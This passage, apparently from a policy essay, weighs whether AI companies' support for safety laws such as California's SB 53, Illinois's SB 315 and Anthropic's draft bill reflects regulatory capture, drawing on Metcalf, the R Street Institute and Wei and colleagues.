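SB 53 costs Anthropic little, as the critics say, but it also costs Meta and xAI little because it is flexible. The answer for enforcement is "partly" because the evidence is mixed. Anthropic asked for regulators to have the power to update the rules, but it endorsed the bill only after legislators had removed the audit requirement.

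The answer of "partly" for the European code is harder to interpret. Its signatories accepted a rule against unacceptable risks that they might not otherwise follow. But signing probably cost most of them less than proving their compliance another way, so it is weak evidence of how willing they are to bear costs.

The audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315 is new for OpenAI as well as for most of its rivals, so it doesn't look like a cost shift, but it may do little for safety if the frameworks are weak. OpenAI accepted the requirement but didn't propose it, so its support is better evidence that it will tolerate the audit than that it wants one.

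The "yes" for Anthropic's draft bill in the first row also needs qualifying. Illinois will already require some of the outside evaluation, and protection from another government suspension like the one in June 2026 could be worth more to Anthropic than the cost of the rest of the evaluation. But that protection would also cover Anthropic's rivals.

The draft also shows why the answers shouldn't be added up into a score. It does well on new duties and enforcement, but blocking an excellent state law could outweigh everything else it does. Blocking only duplicate paperwork would hardly matter.

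### A company's motive and a law's merit

Three of the six questions are about the law itself: whether the practice prevents harm, whether other methods are acceptable, and whether legislators can later demand more. Their answers would be the same if a university had proposed the law. The remaining questions are about the company behind it. They help to estimate what the law will cost that company and why the company wants it, but a legislator who is certain of the motive may still not know how to vote.

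A proposal made for selfish reasons can still be good law. In 1906 the large meatpackers wanted their small competitors to bear the same losses from condemned animals that they did, and the public probably gained from the inspections anyway. Similarly, if Congress required ASL-3 safeguards at the request of a developer that already had them and only wanted to slow its competitors down, those competitors' models would still be harder to steal.

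A sincere proposal can also be bad law. If Anthropic had sincerely recommended its original three-month testing interval and a legislature had made it law, every developer would have had to rush its tests until the legislature amended it.

Motive still matters because legislators often depend on a company for evidence they can't check, and a company with a financial interest in the outcome may choose evidence that favors it. Motive also helps predict what the company will do after the law passes. A company that mainly wanted to burden its rivals will probably resist exemptions for small developers, while one that wanted the law to keep it from skimping on safety should be willing to accept them. A suspicious motive is a good reason to get a second opinion on the evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence is wrong.

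The R Street Institute describes another, defensive motive. Companies may help write rules because they expect more expensive ones if they stay away. Lehane's explanation of OpenAI's support for state laws seems to fit this. A company with this motive will push for a weak law, which saves its rivals money too.

### Are AI safety rules especially easy to capture?

Some scholars think safety rules for AI deserve more suspicion than most regulation. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, which he defines as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. He accepts that researchers, politicians and the public support safety rules, but worries that few people have examined how companies could exploit that support. He also describes the harms and injustices that captured rules would probably create.

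According to a summary of Metcalf's paper, the risk is high because the technology is complicated, the stakes are high and a few companies hold most of the power. Complexity makes officials depend on the companies' experts. High stakes make it hard for politicians to vote against any rule labelled "safety", even one that would achieve little. And a few companies can organise their lobbying more easily than thousands of start-ups or millions of users.

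The R Street Institute adds that competition gives established developers a reason to want protection. It reports that the lead at the frontier has alternated between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023. But this competition also makes raising rivals' costs a riskier strategy. When the lead changes this often, a company can't be sure its compliance will still be the cheapest when a law takes effect.

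Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, argued in response to similar warnings that not every safety rule is a case of capture. It pointed out that even challengers to the largest companies were asking governments to intervene. Musk's support for SB 1047 is a later example, since his company had more catching up to do than OpenAI or Google.

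Another reply is that capture is a serious danger but is likely to produce too little regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, and the experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Google's and Microsoft's lobbying over the European code supports the experts' view more than Metcalf's, as does OpenAI's lobbying over the New York law, if Calvin describes it correctly. Seventeen interviews and a few lobbying campaigns can't rule out the other kind of capture, which would be harder to spot because the company would appear to be supporting safety.

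The remedy a person prefers depends partly on which kind of capture they fear. Metcalf reviews several existing proposals and, according to the same summary, finds them insufficient or not fully worked out. Wei and colleagues recommend technical expertise in government and civil society, non-industry funding for research, and procedural safeguards such as an independent review of new rules. These measures would help against both kinds of capture. An official who understands how models work can ask whether a cheaper method would be as safe, and can tell when a company exaggerates how hard a test is.

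The R Street Institute would rely on private governance instead. Insurers, standards bodies and rating firms would compete to set rules, and those that approved unsafe models would lose credibility and customers. The institute compares them with credit-rating agencies, but those agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage investments that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis, and the banks that sold those investments paid for the ratings. Competition between raters can reward the most lenient one. Private rules also work best when the people at risk are customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Someone harmed by a pathogen that a stranger designed with an AI model could not have protected themselves by switching companies.

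Public expertise is also hard to protect. Cuéllar, for example, moved from California's working group to Anthropic. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced his advice, but a waiting period before such moves would make it easier to tell. California considered a waiting period for AI auditors but dropped it.
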